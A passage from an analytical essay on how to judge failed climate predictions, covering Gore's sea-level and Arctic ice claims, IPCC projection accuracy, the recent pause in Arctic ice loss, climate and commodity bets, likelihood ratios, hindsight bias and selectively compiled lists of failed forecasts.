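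The first item on the list was a sea level rise of up to 20 feet "in the near future". Burton called the scene "distinctly alarmist". Both sides accepted that Greenland's ice would take millennia to raise the sea by about that much, so Burton found that the scene departed from the consensus to the extent that it suggested such a rise might happen soon.

The climate scientists at RealClimate (2007) defended Gore, pointing out that the film gives no timescale and that the sea stood about 20 feet higher some 125,000 years ago, when the world was only slightly warmer. They are right about the wording. As the judgment quotes him, Gore said that "this is what would happen" if Greenland "broke up and melted", or if half of its ice and half of West Antarctica's did. That is a conditional projection with no date, so a lack of flooding by any particular year would not prove it wrong.

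The film's physics was sound, but its presentation was misleading because it gave no date for the flooding, the fact viewers most needed. Gore said how many people live in each flooded area today and showed the water reaching the World Trade Center memorial site. Few viewers would have guessed that he might be describing the year 3000. The revised guidance for teachers sensibly warned that pupils "might get the impression" that the rise could come within decades.

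Another of the nine items was a claim about something that had already happened. Gore said that the citizens of "these Pacific nations have all had to evacuate to New Zealand". Burton found no evidence of any such evacuation. RealClimate conceded only "one unwise choice of tense", which is too generous because the statement was false.

### How many centuries?

Research since then has made the millennia in the judgment look too confident, although it doesn't bring 20 feet anywhere near the present century. Nauels and colleagues compared seven simplified sea level models, some of them in several versions, and ran them to the year 2300. They published the results in September 2026 as Nauels, Möller and colleagues, in *Sea Level Emulator Intercomparison Project (SLEIP) Phase 1*. For 2100 the middle estimates cluster around 0.35 metres with very low emissions and 0.85 metres with very high ones.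 The results for 2300 vary far more:

| Path of emissions | Central estimate for 2300 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C | 0.93 m | 0.30 to 3.15 m |
| Warming overshoots, then falls back | 1.36 m | 0.56 to 10.85 m |
| Roughly current policies | 2.08 m | 0.97 to 11.00 m |

The range runs from the 17th percentile of the lowest model to the 83rd percentile of the highest, so it is wider than any one model's. Most of the disagreement concerns Antarctica, particularly whether parts of its ice sheet could collapse quickly.

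Under roughly current policies, a rise of 20 feet (about 6 metres) would most likely come well after 2300, though in some models it could come sooner. With very high emissions, the models' middle estimates for 2300 range from about 2 metres to about 10. Reaching 20 feet by 2300 would require an average rise of 22 millimetres a year from now on, nearly six times the present rate.

The comparison with 125,000 years ago has since become more worrying. RealClimate described that period as a degree or two warmer than 2007. *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025) puts it at only 0.5 to 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, with the sea probably several metres higher. The world has already warmed by about 1.2°C, enough to raise the sea by several metres over the coming centuries, according to TerraDaily's report on the research. The comparison isn't exact, because carbon dioxide levels then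 were no higher than before the industrial era, so something else must have caused the warmth. But it supports Gore on how far the sea might eventually rise, though it doesn't show how fast.

### A good total with a bad part

Scientific assessments gave much less dramatic figures than AFP or Gore and have been much more accurate. In 1996 the IPCC projected that the sea would most likely rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues compared this projection with satellite measurements and found a rise of about 9 centimetres (Tulane University, *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*).

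The projection was also more accurate than a simple baseline. The sea rose by an average of 1.85 millimetres a year between 1901 and 2025, according to Nauels and colleagues. Extending that rate for 30 years gives a rise of 5.6 centimetres. A baseline calculated in 1996 would have been even lower, because this average includes the fast rise of the decades since.

Yet the IPCC underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. Scientists then knew little about how warm ocean water could destabilise Antarctic ice from below, and Greenland's ice has flowed into the sea faster than they foresaw. The error in a total is the sum of the errors in its parts:

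error in total = error in ice sheets + error in everything else

With the rounded figures, this gives −1 = −2 + 1. The IPCC must have overestimated the other contributions combined by about a centimetre, which offset roughly half of its error on the ice sheets. The size of the offset is uncertain because it is a small difference between rounded numbers. At the latest average rate since 1993, 3.40 millimetres a year, the sea rises by about 10 centimetres in 30 years, which makes the error in the total larger and the offset smaller.

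Offsetting errors matter because they may stop cancelling out. Suppose a projection is 2 centimetres too low for the ice sheets after 30 years, and that error doubles every 30 years while an opposite error stays at 1 centimetre. The total would be 1 centimetre too low after 30 years, 3 after 60 and 7 after 90, so a forecaster praised for the first result would end up badly wrong. Mitchell's 1970 temperature projection also relied on two errors that happened to cancel. The IPCC deserves credit for getting the total right, but that is little evidence that current projections have the ice sheets right.

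The IPCC's fifth assessment dates from 2013, so there are fewer years of observations to check its projections against. Slangen and colleagues (2022) found them "highly consistent" with the changes observed between 2007 and 2018. Camargo and colleagues, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, tested them more strictly, comparing them region by region with satellite data up to 2022. After they filtered out short-term fluctuations, the projections agreed with the observations, within a 90 per cent confidence interval, across 96 per cent of the ocean area they examined. Globally, the satellites measured a rise of 3.74 millimetres a year, and the IPCC had projected 4.

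The 96 per cent is a little less impressive than it sounds, because Camargo and colleagues tried three filters and judged them partly by how closely the filtered data matched the projections, which favours agreement. The errors can also change direction between projections. The 2013 projections tended to overestimate the water from land, mostly from melting ice, whereas the 1996 projection included far too little from the ice sheets.

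### The latest rates

The rate of sea level rise depends on the years chosen. The figures below come from Nauels and colleagues and from a status brief by the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP).

| Period | Average global rise (mm a year) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1901–2025 | 1.85 | Nauels and colleagues |
| Since 1993 | 3.40 | Nauels and colleagues |
| 2014–2023 | 4.7 | WCRP |
| Since 2018 | 3.84 | Nauels and colleagues |
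| 2024 alone | 5.9 | WCRP |

The acceleration in sea level rise is clear only over longer periods. The 2024 figure alone is a poor basis for alarm, because a single year's rise mostly reflects weather and ocean cycles. Nor do the figures since 2018 establish a reassuring slowdown, because the rate's range of 3.01 to 4.67 nearly reaches the figure for 2014 to 2023. Satellite measurements began in the early 1990s, and NASA researchers did not show until October 2024 that the rate had doubled since then.

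## What one missed date says about a long-run trend

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a missed date counts as evidence about the trend behind it. It is the probability of the miss if one hypothesis about the trend is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 10 is fairly strong evidence for the first hypothesis. A ratio close to 1 hardly helps us choose between the two, even if the miss is embarrassing for the person who made the prediction.

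### The ice that was still there in 2016

A reader in 2009 who has heard Gore's prediction might consider three possibilities: the summer ice is collapsing fast, it is declining steadily towards an ice-free summer some decades away, or it has no long-run trend. The reader gives each possibility a probability (the prior) and waits until the end of 2016. The numbers are illustrative, except for the 0.25, which is the chance of the ice surviving implied by Gore's 75 per cent.

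| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of no ice-free summer by 2016 | Prior × chance | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast collapse | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.06 |
| Steady decline | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.686 | 0.82 |
| No trend | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.12 |

The products in the fourth column add up to 0.836, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column.

The miss was 3.9 times as probable under steady decline as under fast collapse (0.98 ÷ 0.25), so the probability of fast collapse falls from one in five to about one in seventeen. But a reader who believed in steady decline and one who believed in no trend would both have expected ice in 2016. The ratio between those two hypotheses is 0.98, and the probability of no trend rises only from 10 to 12 per cent. Anyone who concluded from Gore's missed date that climate change is a hoax treated a ratio of 0.98 as overwhelming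 evidence.

The updated probabilities also depend on the prior. A campaigner who started with 60 per cent on fast collapse, 35 per cent on steady decline and 5 per cent on no trend would still put 28 per cent on fast collapse after the same miss, which isn't unreasonable given a single result.

### What would tell decline from no trend

To tell steady decline from no trend, we need an observation that is much more probable under one than the other. The order of the yearly minimums works well because the 20 lowest of the 48 in NSIDC's record are also the 20 most recent. If there were no trend and every year were independent, the chance of that would be about 1 in 17 trillion.

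This figure greatly overstates the evidence, because neighbouring years resemble each other. A rough correction is to treat every four years as one observation. The record then has 12 blocks, and with no trend, the chance that the lowest five are the last five is 1 in 792. Even a steady decline would often leave a few years out of order because of noise. If we assume it produces this result only 1 time in 20, the result is still about 40 times as likely under steady decline as under no trend. That would raise the odds of steady decline over no trend from 7 to 1 to roughly 270 to 1.

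The tidy order doesn't show that the decline is still going on, though, because it would look the same if the ice had dropped once, around 2007, and stayed at the new level. *Regime change for Arctic sea ice*, from Net Zero Watch, a British group critical of climate policy, favours this reading and cites the ice researcher Harry Stern in support. Stern does describe a change of regime, from thick, rough ice to thinner and more uniform ice, but he expects the ice to keep shrinking as the world warms. To tell a single drop from a continuing decline, we have to look at the years since the drop.

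### Twenty years without a significant decline

*Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years* (England, Polvani and colleagues, 2025) measured the trend in September sea ice extent from 2005 to 2024. Extent shrank by 0.35 million square kilometres a decade in NSIDC's index and by 0.29 million in a European one. Neither trend is statistically significant, meaning that year-to-year variation could produce a slope that large even with no underlying decline.

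The best estimate is still that the ice lost 0.6 to 0.7 million square kilometres over the two decades, so this does not show that it stopped shrinking. But the loss did slow. The ice shrank four to five times as fast from 1993 to 2012, and the slowdown appears in every month, not only September. According to PIOMAS, the volume of ice fell between 2010 and 2024 at only a seventh of its long-term rate.

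England and colleagues then asked how often climate models produce such a pause. For every model with at least ten runs, they counted the runs in which September ice shrank more slowly than 0.29 million square kilometres a decade between 2005 and 2024. The chance averaged nearly 20 per cent across the models, ranging from zero in two models to about 40 per cent in others.

Among the model runs in which ice loss paused, nearly half stayed paused for another five years and about a quarter for another ten. These odds are uncertain by about 25 percentage points either way. They may also be too high, because England and colleagues could calculate them only for models that produce pauses fairly often. *A surprising, but not unexpected, multi-decadal hiatus in Arctic sea ice decline* (Polvani, England and Screen, 2025), presented at a conference earlier the same year, put the chance of ten more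 years at roughly 30 per cent. When the simulated pauses ended, the ice usually shrank faster than its long-term rate for a while.

Once you know what happened, it is easy to find a model run that matches it, so it helps that two earlier studies had raised the possibility of a long pause in ice loss. In 2011, Kay and colleagues examined six runs of a single model and found that, until the middle of this century, September ice could still grow for a couple of decades even in a warming world. In 2015, when ice loss had paused for only seven years, Swart and colleagues found that pauses of that length were common in the models and that much longer ones were plausible. England and colleagues call both studies "remarkably prescient". The praise is fair, but the studies showed only that a long pause could happen and did not forecast one for these particular decades. Yeager and colleagues did make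 a forecast in 2015, using ocean conditions to predict slower loss of winter ice in the Atlantic sector over the following decade, and it came true.

### What caused the pause?

England and colleagues think internal variability played an important part in slowing the loss of ice, because more than 85 per cent of their models have a forced decline faster than the observed one. They are much less sure that variability explains all of the slowdown. About half of the models show the forced decline itself slowing modestly after 2005, and the other half show it speeding up.

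The models may be missing the effect of smoke from northern forest fires, which have increased and which the standard scenarios leave out. Adding recent fires to one model made the September ice recover quickly, but a similar experiment with another model seemed to do the opposite. In *Why the recent slowdown in Arctic sea ice loss is only temporary*, written for Carbon Brief, England (2025) names natural swings in the tropical Pacific and the North Atlantic as the main suspected causes, but says that nobody has yet quantified the causes. The words "only temporary" in the title therefore sound more certain than the research behind them.

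Thoman suggests a geographic reason for the slowdown that has less to do with luck. The ice at lower Arctic latitudes now mostly melts by early September, and the remaining ice lies largely north of 76 degrees, where strong sunshine lasts for a much shorter part of the year. If geography accounts for much of the slowdown, ice loss may take longer to catch up with its earlier trend than it would after a run of favourable weather.

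### Does a theory that allows for pauses explain anything?

Critics can object that scientists blamed greenhouse gases when the ice shrank quickly, and now call a long pause consistent with the same theory. Morrison (2025), an opponent of mainstream climate policy, calls the claim of consistency "utter bunk". In *The Consistent-With Chronicles*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2008) had already made the argument more carefully about temperatures, asking which observations would be *in*consistent with climate models. If there are none, Pielke argued, then calling an observation consistent with them is meaningless.

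Pielke was right to ask. RealClimate (2008) replied that eight years of cooling would not contradict the models, since one model run had a cooling trend over 20 years. That is true, but it also means that passing an eight-year test would have been weak evidence for the models. The range of model results can be just as wide for ice. *Predicted Arctic sea ice trends over time* (Gavin, 2025) gives the models of the early 2010s a 95 per cent range for September ice of between 1.4 and 20 per cent lost per decade, and hardly any plausible record would fall outside that.

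The likelihood ratio gives a better answer than "consistent" or "inconsistent". If the pause had a 20 per cent chance of occurring under continuing decline and a 90 per cent chance under a permanent levelling-off after 2007, then it favours levelling-off by a ratio of 4.5. Someone who previously thought continuing decline 20 times as likely should now think it only about four times as likely. The true shift is probably smaller, because England and colleagues picked the years 2005 to 2024 after noticing the slowdown, and a pause is more likely in some 20-year period than in those exact years. The shift still isn't zero, so scientists who say that the pause changes nothing are overstating their case, much as the critics do.

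Some models have also failed. In the generation from about 2003 and 2004, September ice shrank by an average of 4.5 per cent a decade, while the real rate from 1979 to 2024 was 11 per cent. Only five of the 46 runs exceeded 10 per cent. Gavin calls these projections "terrible". The newest generation gets the long-term loss about right, but its developers already knew about the earlier mismatch, so this is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. The pause is also evidence against the two models that never produced one. In both, the climate responds very strongly to greenhouse gases and the ice disappears too fast.

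England and colleagues' figures are enough to answer Pielke's question. If a 20-year pause has a 20 per cent chance, and one in four such pauses lasts ten years longer, then a pause from 2005 to 2034 has about a 5 per cent chance. A September record still flat in 2034 would therefore be hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with the models.

### The record-low winters of 2025 and 2026

The pause has already ended in winter. In *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline*, Chan, Silvano and Josey (2026) looked separately at the months when the ice grows (November to January) and when it peaks (February and March). From 2024 to 2025 the average extent fell by 0.72 million square kilometres in the growth months and 0.93 million in the peak months, both the largest one-year drops on record. The next winter had another record low for the growth months and the second-lowest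 peak.

With those two winters included, the 20-year decline is statistically significant again. The 30-year decline had remained significant throughout. Chan and colleagues also selected model runs with a similar sudden drop, and in those runs the peak-season decline had a more than 75 per cent chance of staying significant until 2030.

This is evidence against a permanent levelling-off, at least in winter, and it came soon after critics had started to cite the pause. It doesn't show that the September pause is over, because the September minimums of 2025 and 2026 were much like those of the previous two decades. A finding of "no significant trend" can also be fragile. Two winters were enough to reverse this one, and a couple of icy winters could conceivably restore it.

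The highest daily extent of Arctic sea ice in the latest winter is effectively tied for the lowest winter maximum on record. CIRES's *Arctic sea ice record low maximum strikes again* (2026) puts it at 14.29 million square kilometres, compared with 14.31 million the year before.

### Those who expected recovery or cooling

Critics of the early ice predictions have made the same mistake in the other direction by comparing later years with 2012. That year was so extreme that almost any later year looks like a recovery. The 2026 minimum is about 35 per cent larger than the 2012 minimum but 33 per cent smaller than the average for 1979 to 1992. The comparison also depends on the region chosen. According to Thoman, the seas north of Siberia have regained a little summer ice over the past six years, while the seas on the Atlantic side have kept losing it since the 1990s.

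*More 'Now It Can Be Told'* (2025), on the conservative American website Hot Air, says Arctic ice has been "stable" for 20 years. It uses this to criticize the broadcaster David Attenborough, who said in 2022 that the Arctic could be free of summer ice by 2035. "Stable" describes the September minimums since 2007 tolerably well. But 2035 hasn't arrived, and a flat stretch now is only modest evidence about how much ice there will be then. Rice (2025), in *Another pause*, compares the argument to earlier claims that global warming had paused.

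In 2005 the Russian solar physicists Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev bet the British climate scientist James Annan $10,000 that the world would be cooler in 2012–2017 than it had been in 1998–2003. They believed that the sun affects temperatures more than greenhouse gases do, and scientists expected the sun to enter a quieter phase (Mail & Guardian's *Betting on the planet's future*, 2005). The terms specified the US National Climatic Data Center's global surface record as the measure (reprinted in Climate Crocks' *Climate Deniers Lose 10k Bet on Global Cooling*, 2018).

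The world warmed, so Annan won the bet. According to *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost* (Waldman, 2018), the two physicists did not pay. Bashkirtsev instead proposed a new $100,000 bet over another eight years, which Annan declined.

Comparing two six-year averages was a much better test than most dated predictions. The midpoints of the two periods are 14 years apart, so warming of 0.2°C a decade would make the second period about 0.28°C warmer. If single years scatter by about 0.1°C around the trend, the difference between the two averages scatters by only 0.06°C. The expected warming was nearly five times that scatter, even though the comparison began with 1998, an unusually hot year. The result counts heavily against the physicists' forecast. It counts less against the idea that the sun has some influence, which warming doesn't rule out.

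Annan has lost a bet as well. According to a reader's comment under *Don't climate bet against the house* (Gavin, 2021), Annan bet the writer David Whitehouse £100 that at least one year from 2008 to 2011 would be hotter than 1998 in a particular British temperature record. The closest year, 2010, fell short by 0.07°C, and the commenter says that any other record would have given Annan the win. Taking Whitehouse's win as proof that warming had stopped would have repeated the critics' mistake about the missing ice-free summer. Because 1998 was an outlier and the bet covered only four years, Annan could easily lose in a warming world.

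Other forecasts of cooling did no better than the Russians'. The blogger Pierre Gosselin and his readers bet that 2011–2020 would be cooler than 2001–2010, but it was about 0.2°C warmer. The climate modeller Noel Keenlyside and colleagues forecast a spell of global cooling, and RealClimate's contributors offered to bet against it. Keenlyside's team did not accept the bet, which they would have lost.

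The odds people ask for in a bet can suggest how confident they are in a prediction, though refusing a bet doesn't prove bad faith. By Annan's account, the physicist Richard Lindzen, who had said that temperatures would fall, wanted to win $10,000 if they did and pay only $200 if they didn't. On those terms, he would have broken even with a 2 per cent chance of cooling (200 ÷ 10,200). This doesn't show that he thought the chance was that low, since anyone may hold out for a better deal. But a person who expected cooling could have accepted far worse terms and still expected to make money.

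### A wager on five metals

In 1980, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon made a famous bet about the long-run trend in resource prices. Ehrlich thought that a growing population would exhaust the world's resources and drive up their prices, while Simon thought that people would find new supplies and substitutes. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials, and Ehrlich picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They put a notional $200 on each. If the basket's inflation-adjusted price had risen by September 1990, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich would pay Simon.

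All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. People have since cited the result as proof that scarcity is nothing to worry about.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, reran the bet for every possible ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of the 99 periods, and 1980 to 1990 was among his 15 worst. Other counts give different answers:

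| Analysis | Version of the bet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 99 ten-year periods, 1900–2008 | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | 84 periods of 25 years, 1900–2008 | Ehrlich wins 59.5% |
| Our World in Data | each metal separately, decade by decade since 1900 | about half each |
| Kirchner | one long bet starting in 1900 | Simon ahead for 99 years; three of the five metals dearer by 2024 |

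The second pair of results comes from Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) and Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*. Ross Emmett and a colleague also conclude in *Better lucky than good* (2022) that Ehrlich should have won more often than not with a carefully chosen basket.

Kiel and colleagues' 61.6 per cent is weaker evidence for Ehrlich than it looks. Their ten-year periods overlap, and 109 years of prices contain only about ten separate decades. If each side had an even chance in each decade, Ehrlich would still have a 38 per cent chance of winning at least six decades out of ten. Their data also end in 2008, after a steep rise in metal prices, and the periods ending that year were the best for Ehrlich. The counts therefore show that ten years of metal prices are very weak evidence of who was right, and they don't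 show that Ehrlich was.

Our World in Data makes a better argument for Simon than the wager does. The world now produces about 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900, and 250 times as much nickel, yet the prices of the five metals have mostly ended up near where they started. That would be surprising if the world were running short of them. The wager couldn't have shown this because it mostly measured the business cycle, while both men's theories were about the long run.

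### "Right about the trend, wrong only about the date"

*Betting planet revisited* (2011) quotes The Economist as saying that Ehrlich "showed bad timing", because commodity prices had peaked in the late 1970s. Many people whose predicted dates have passed offer the same defence, which has two parts that both need checking.

Ehrlich could reasonably blame the timing, since a different decade might well have gone the other way. But that defence also requires the predicted long-run trend to be real, and prices had been roughly flat for more than a century. The same defence would be much stronger for Annan's lost £100 bet, because the warming continued, instruments recorded it independently of Annan, and Annan won another bet with a longer window.

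The early predictions of an ice-free Arctic are harder to judge because the summer ice has declined. But most of the specialists who rejected those dates also expected it to decline. Maslowski and Wadhams differed from them in how soon they thought the ice would go, so the date was most of what they had to contribute. They deserve no more credit for being right about the direction than colleagues who said the 2030s or later. In the worked example, a continuing decline doesn't favor fast collapse over steady decline, since both hypotheses include one. The trend would have been little help to a shipowner who had ordered vessels for an ice-free polar route in 2013.

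The plea is therefore fairest when the argument was about whether a trend existed and the date was a rough illustration. It also helps if the forecaster gave a margin of error at the time and the miss was not far outside it. A forecaster who says "about 2035, give or take ten years" and sees the event in 2047 has made a small mistake. But if the forecast was made in 2007 for 2013 and the event still hasn't happened in 2026, the wait has already been more than three times as long as predicted.

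A forecaster may reasonably move a date once, for a stated reason, but each new date is a new forecast, and the old miss still counts. Suppose that after the 2016 miss, believers in fast collapse name a second deadline and then a third, each time giving a 75 per cent chance that the ice will be gone by then. Under steady decline, suppose the ice has a 95 per cent chance of surviving the second deadline and a 90 per cent chance of surviving the third. If it survives both, the probability of fast collapse falls from 6 per cent after the first miss to 1.6 per cent after the second and 0.5 per cent after the third.

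Believers can avoid this only by dropping the deadline and saying that the collapse will come eventually. That forecast would earn them no credit, because no outcome could count against it.

One warning sign is a wait that never gets shorter. In 2007 Maslowski's date was six years away, and in 2010 it was still six years away. That makes little sense for a quantity expected to fall to zero at a measured rate, because three years of decline should shorten the wait by three years. A constant wait can be sensible for something like an earthquake, which may be no closer after ten quiet years than it was before.

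People who expect cooling have also postponed their predictions. Bashkirtsev offered a second bet on cooling in a later period without settling the first. Gosselin lost a bet on 2011–2020, then bet that 2021–2030 would be cooler. That forecast at least has a date, so anyone can check it at the end of 2030.

Scientists who call the pause in September ice loss temporary are also asking for more time, and they should face the same test if September ice is still not declining in 2034.

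## How selective recall distorts the record

Editors and campaigners choose dramatic predictions to publish. People later repeat the ones that embarrassed an opponent or vindicated a friend, and misremember much of the rest. People still remember Gore's 75 per cent figure, but hardly anyone outside the field will remember the Met Office's forecast for September 2026.

Selective recall means remembering or quoting predictions because of how they turned out or whom they embarrass. It can make a forecaster look much better or worse than their full record warrants, even if every quotation is accurate.

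### Which predictions reach the public

In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck reviewed 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. About 43 per cent gave no indication that the date was uncertain. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 per cent of their forecasts and non-scientists in fewer than half, according to a Carnegie Mellon University release, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). Searches for the forecasts that didn't mention uncertainty also returned more results. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media's bias towards non-scientists may be "anti-uncertainty" rather than "anti-science".

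People who look up old predictions online will find the overconfident ones first, so the search results need careful reading. A confident forecast may be easy to find because newspapers liked it, or because it failed badly and critics have mocked it online ever since.

By the end of 2020, 48 of the 79 predictions had passed their dates, and all 48 were wrong. This counts less against the forecasters than it seems to, because nobody would be around to record a correct forecast that civilisation will end. The average time to catastrophe was 22 years in predictions made before 2000 and 21 years in later ones. According to the release, this means that the apocalypse is always about 20 years away. But many different people made these forecasts, so the steady average doesn't show that any one of them kept moving the date, although some did.

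### How memory changes a forecast

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once we know it, as more predictable than it was. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; journal version 1975) describes one of the first experiments on it. Students at two Israeli universities estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes for each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. These included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the two superpowers agreeing to a joint space programme.

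After the trip, Fischhoff and Beyth unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their figures, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which outcomes they believed had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth checked whether each student's memory errors leaned mostly towards what had happened or away from it. If the errors were random, about half the students would lean each way.

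About three quarters of students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to outcomes they believed had happened. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical answers. According to those lines, students who had given an outcome a 40 per cent chance remembered giving it about 69 per cent if they thought it had happened, and about 32 per cent if they thought it hadn't.

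The students also forgot how often they had been surprised. They reported that 10 per cent of the outcomes they had originally given no chance had come true. But very few of the outcomes they remembered giving less than a 30 per cent chance had come true. A forecaster who doesn't remember being surprised has little reason to change how they forecast.

The bias was much weaker for outcomes that students believed had not happened. Only 57 per cent remembered giving these outcomes lower probabilities than they actually had, which could easily be chance, and in one class about 60 per cent remembered giving higher ones. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people will say "I knew it" after a disaster than that they will forget they expected a disaster that never came. Most of the failed climate predictions in public debate are about disasters that never came.

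After the trips, Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no predictions what they would have predicted. Their answers leaned towards the known outcomes about as much as the memories of the students who had made predictions. So making an explicit forecast seems to give little protection against hindsight bias unless the forecaster keeps it and rereads it.

One weakness of the study is that only 53 per cent of the students who made predictions attended the second session, so Fischhoff and Beyth had to post questionnaires to the rest. But later work has mostly supported the general finding. Roese and Vohs (2012) put the number of papers on hindsight bias at more than 800 and report that the bias affects young and old people around the world. A review by Blank and colleagues describes a 1977 study that found similar distortions in people's memory of how sure they had been about facts,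 such as where the story of Aladdin came from.

Direct replications are more mixed. The best-documented ones repeat a different early experiment by Fischhoff, from 1975, on how people judge events whose outcome they already know. FORRT's replication database lists one success and two failures under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. In 2021, Chen and colleagues replicated the experiment with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. They also reproduced a related 1977 experiment, with 608 participants and a smaller effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The two failures, from 2024 and 2025, were in studies that also examined symptoms of depression. Hindsight bias is probably real, but the failures are a reason to doubt that it appears in every setting.

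People may misremember their past estimates because they can't set aside what they have since learned. Groß and colleagues found in 2023 that this happened even when people had learned only the true values of *other* items of the same kind. Their estimates for new items also improved, according to *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*. If this explanation is right, hindsight bias is partly a side effect of learning.

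It is less clear how much scientists misremember their own professional predictions. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* quotes a 2026 paper in which Blank and colleagues write that people have taken for granted that they do.

### A list of failures

A full record of old predictions would largely make up for bad memory, but people usually find a list that somebody compiled to make a point.

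The best-known list is *Wrong Again*, which Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy published in 2019 for the Competitive Enterprise Institute. It contains 30 predictions, according to *Goose eggs no climate doomsday warning has come true*, including some by Al Gore and the then Prince Charles. Ebell and Milloy looked for especially wild predictions by prominent people in government and science. They thanked Tony Heller, who had collected many of the press cuttings for his own website.

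Selecting only failures produces a list of failures, whatever the overall record. If prominent people had made 1,000 dated predictions, Ebell and Milloy could have found their 30 failures whether 970 of the predictions had come true or 970 had failed. Such a list is equally likely under a very good record and a very bad one, so we can't use it to judge which is nearer the truth.

It does support Ebell and Milloy's narrower claim that people in respected positions have made failed apocalyptic predictions. This matters because a reader might otherwise trust a forecast based on the speaker's title. It also shows that newspapers printed such predictions with little scepticism.

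The economist Walter Williams went further in *Idiotic Environmental Predictions* (2019), citing the list and asking readers how many restrictions and taxes they would have urged at the time to avoid the predicted calamities. It is a good question, but we can't answer it from a list of failures alone. We would also need to count the warnings that justified action, such as the one about CFCs and the ozone layer, and compare the consequences of heeding all the warnings with those of ignoring them all.

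Lists of this kind also repeat one another. Ronald Bailey wrote an article in 2000 about predictions from the first Earth Day. According to Reason's *Happy Earth Day*, Mark Perry took 18 of them for his own list in 2016, and the Daily Caller published another list that drew on the same article. FEE then ran Perry's list as *18 Spectacularly Wrong Prophecies from the First Earth Day* (2016). A failed prediction that appears in four places may therefore come from one person's research.

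Some entries are not clear failures. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Didn't the First Earth Day's Predictions Come True?* concedes that some Earth Day predictions rested on faulty logic, but argues that others failed because they changed what people did. That defence needs the same sort of evidence as in the ozone case. Other entries are deadlines for action that the compiler treated as dates of disaster. Homewood (2021), in *A Short History of Climate Alarm!*, lists Prince Charles's 2009 claim that there were 96 months left to save the world, and remarks that the world has not ended as predicted. The claim was foolishly precise, but it was not a prediction that the world would end in 2017.

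Homewood admits that the IPCC's official reports "invariably shy away from making such predictions". Most of his examples come from interviews, speeches and press reports, so even if his list were entirely accurate, it would be little help in judging the quality of the IPCC's assessments.

### A list of underestimates

People who think the IPCC is too cautious also collect missed predictions. In 2012, *How the IPCC Underestimated Climate Change*, published in Scientific American, listed eight. The writer again chose examples by their outcome, looking for subjects on which events had apparently outpaced the IPCC's predictions.

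| Subject | The IPCC's position | What the article compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2010 | 7.7 to 9.7 billion tonnes of carbon | 9.1 billion tonnes, inside the range |
| Warming by 2100 | 4.3 to 11.5°F (2.4 to 6.4°C) | another projection, of 6.3 to 13.3°F |
| Arctic summer ice | safe until at least 2050 | faster loss than in the models |
| Ice sheets | little change for 50 to 100 years | ice loss in Greenland and Antarctica |
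| Sea level | a rise of 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year since 1990 |
| Ocean acidification | not mentioned before 2007 | acidity already rising |
| Thawing permafrost | no projection | some thawing under way |
| Tipping points | no projection | no settled answer |

Only three of the article's eight items (Arctic ice, ice sheets and sea level) compare a projection with measurements that went against it. The emissions figure was inside the IPCC's range, by the article's own account. The temperature item gives a forecast for 2100 under the heading "Reality". The last three are complaints that the IPCC left something out, which may be fair criticism but isn't a missed prediction.

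The sea level example also depends on which report we choose. The article uses a figure of 2 millimetres a year from the IPCC's 2001 report. The 1996 projection turned out to be nearly right, so a list of underestimates leaves it out.

The article can fairly show that a cautious scientific body may err on the low side, as the IPCC did on the ice sheets, but not that the IPCC errs low in general.

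Scientific American told readers that scientists now expected an ice-free Arctic in "years, not decades", but fourteen years later the ice is still there. Most specialists had never expected it to go so soon, so the article had presented a bolder view as the general one. In the same article, the climate scientist Michael Mann said that it no longer looked tenable to treat 2007 as an aberration from which the ice would recover, and so far he has been right.

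Ebell and Milloy's list and the Scientific American article seem to contradict each other, since the first suggests that experts exaggerate and the second that they play things down. Both could be right, because public figures talking to reporters may well lean towards alarm while committees drafting reports lean towards caution. But both lists consist of predictions chosen for how they turned out, so they can't establish either tendency.

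A rule for which forecasts to include helps limit selective recall. The blog Fabius Maximus (2018) called for a comprehensive list of climate forecasts and defined a forecast as an event with a date, or a narrow range of dates, in an easily checked source. This definition covers forecasts whether or not they failed. But the blog, which is critical of climate alarm, then invited readers to post the forecasts they had found, and its readers will mostly remember the ones that make alarm look silly.

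### Counting a whole literature

The claim that scientists in the 1970s predicted an ice age shows the value of a proper count. For years, people argued about it with what Fleck and Connolley (2008) call "competing anecdotes". Critics would cite *The Cooling World*, a 1975 Newsweek story, and defenders would cite a paper about greenhouse gases.

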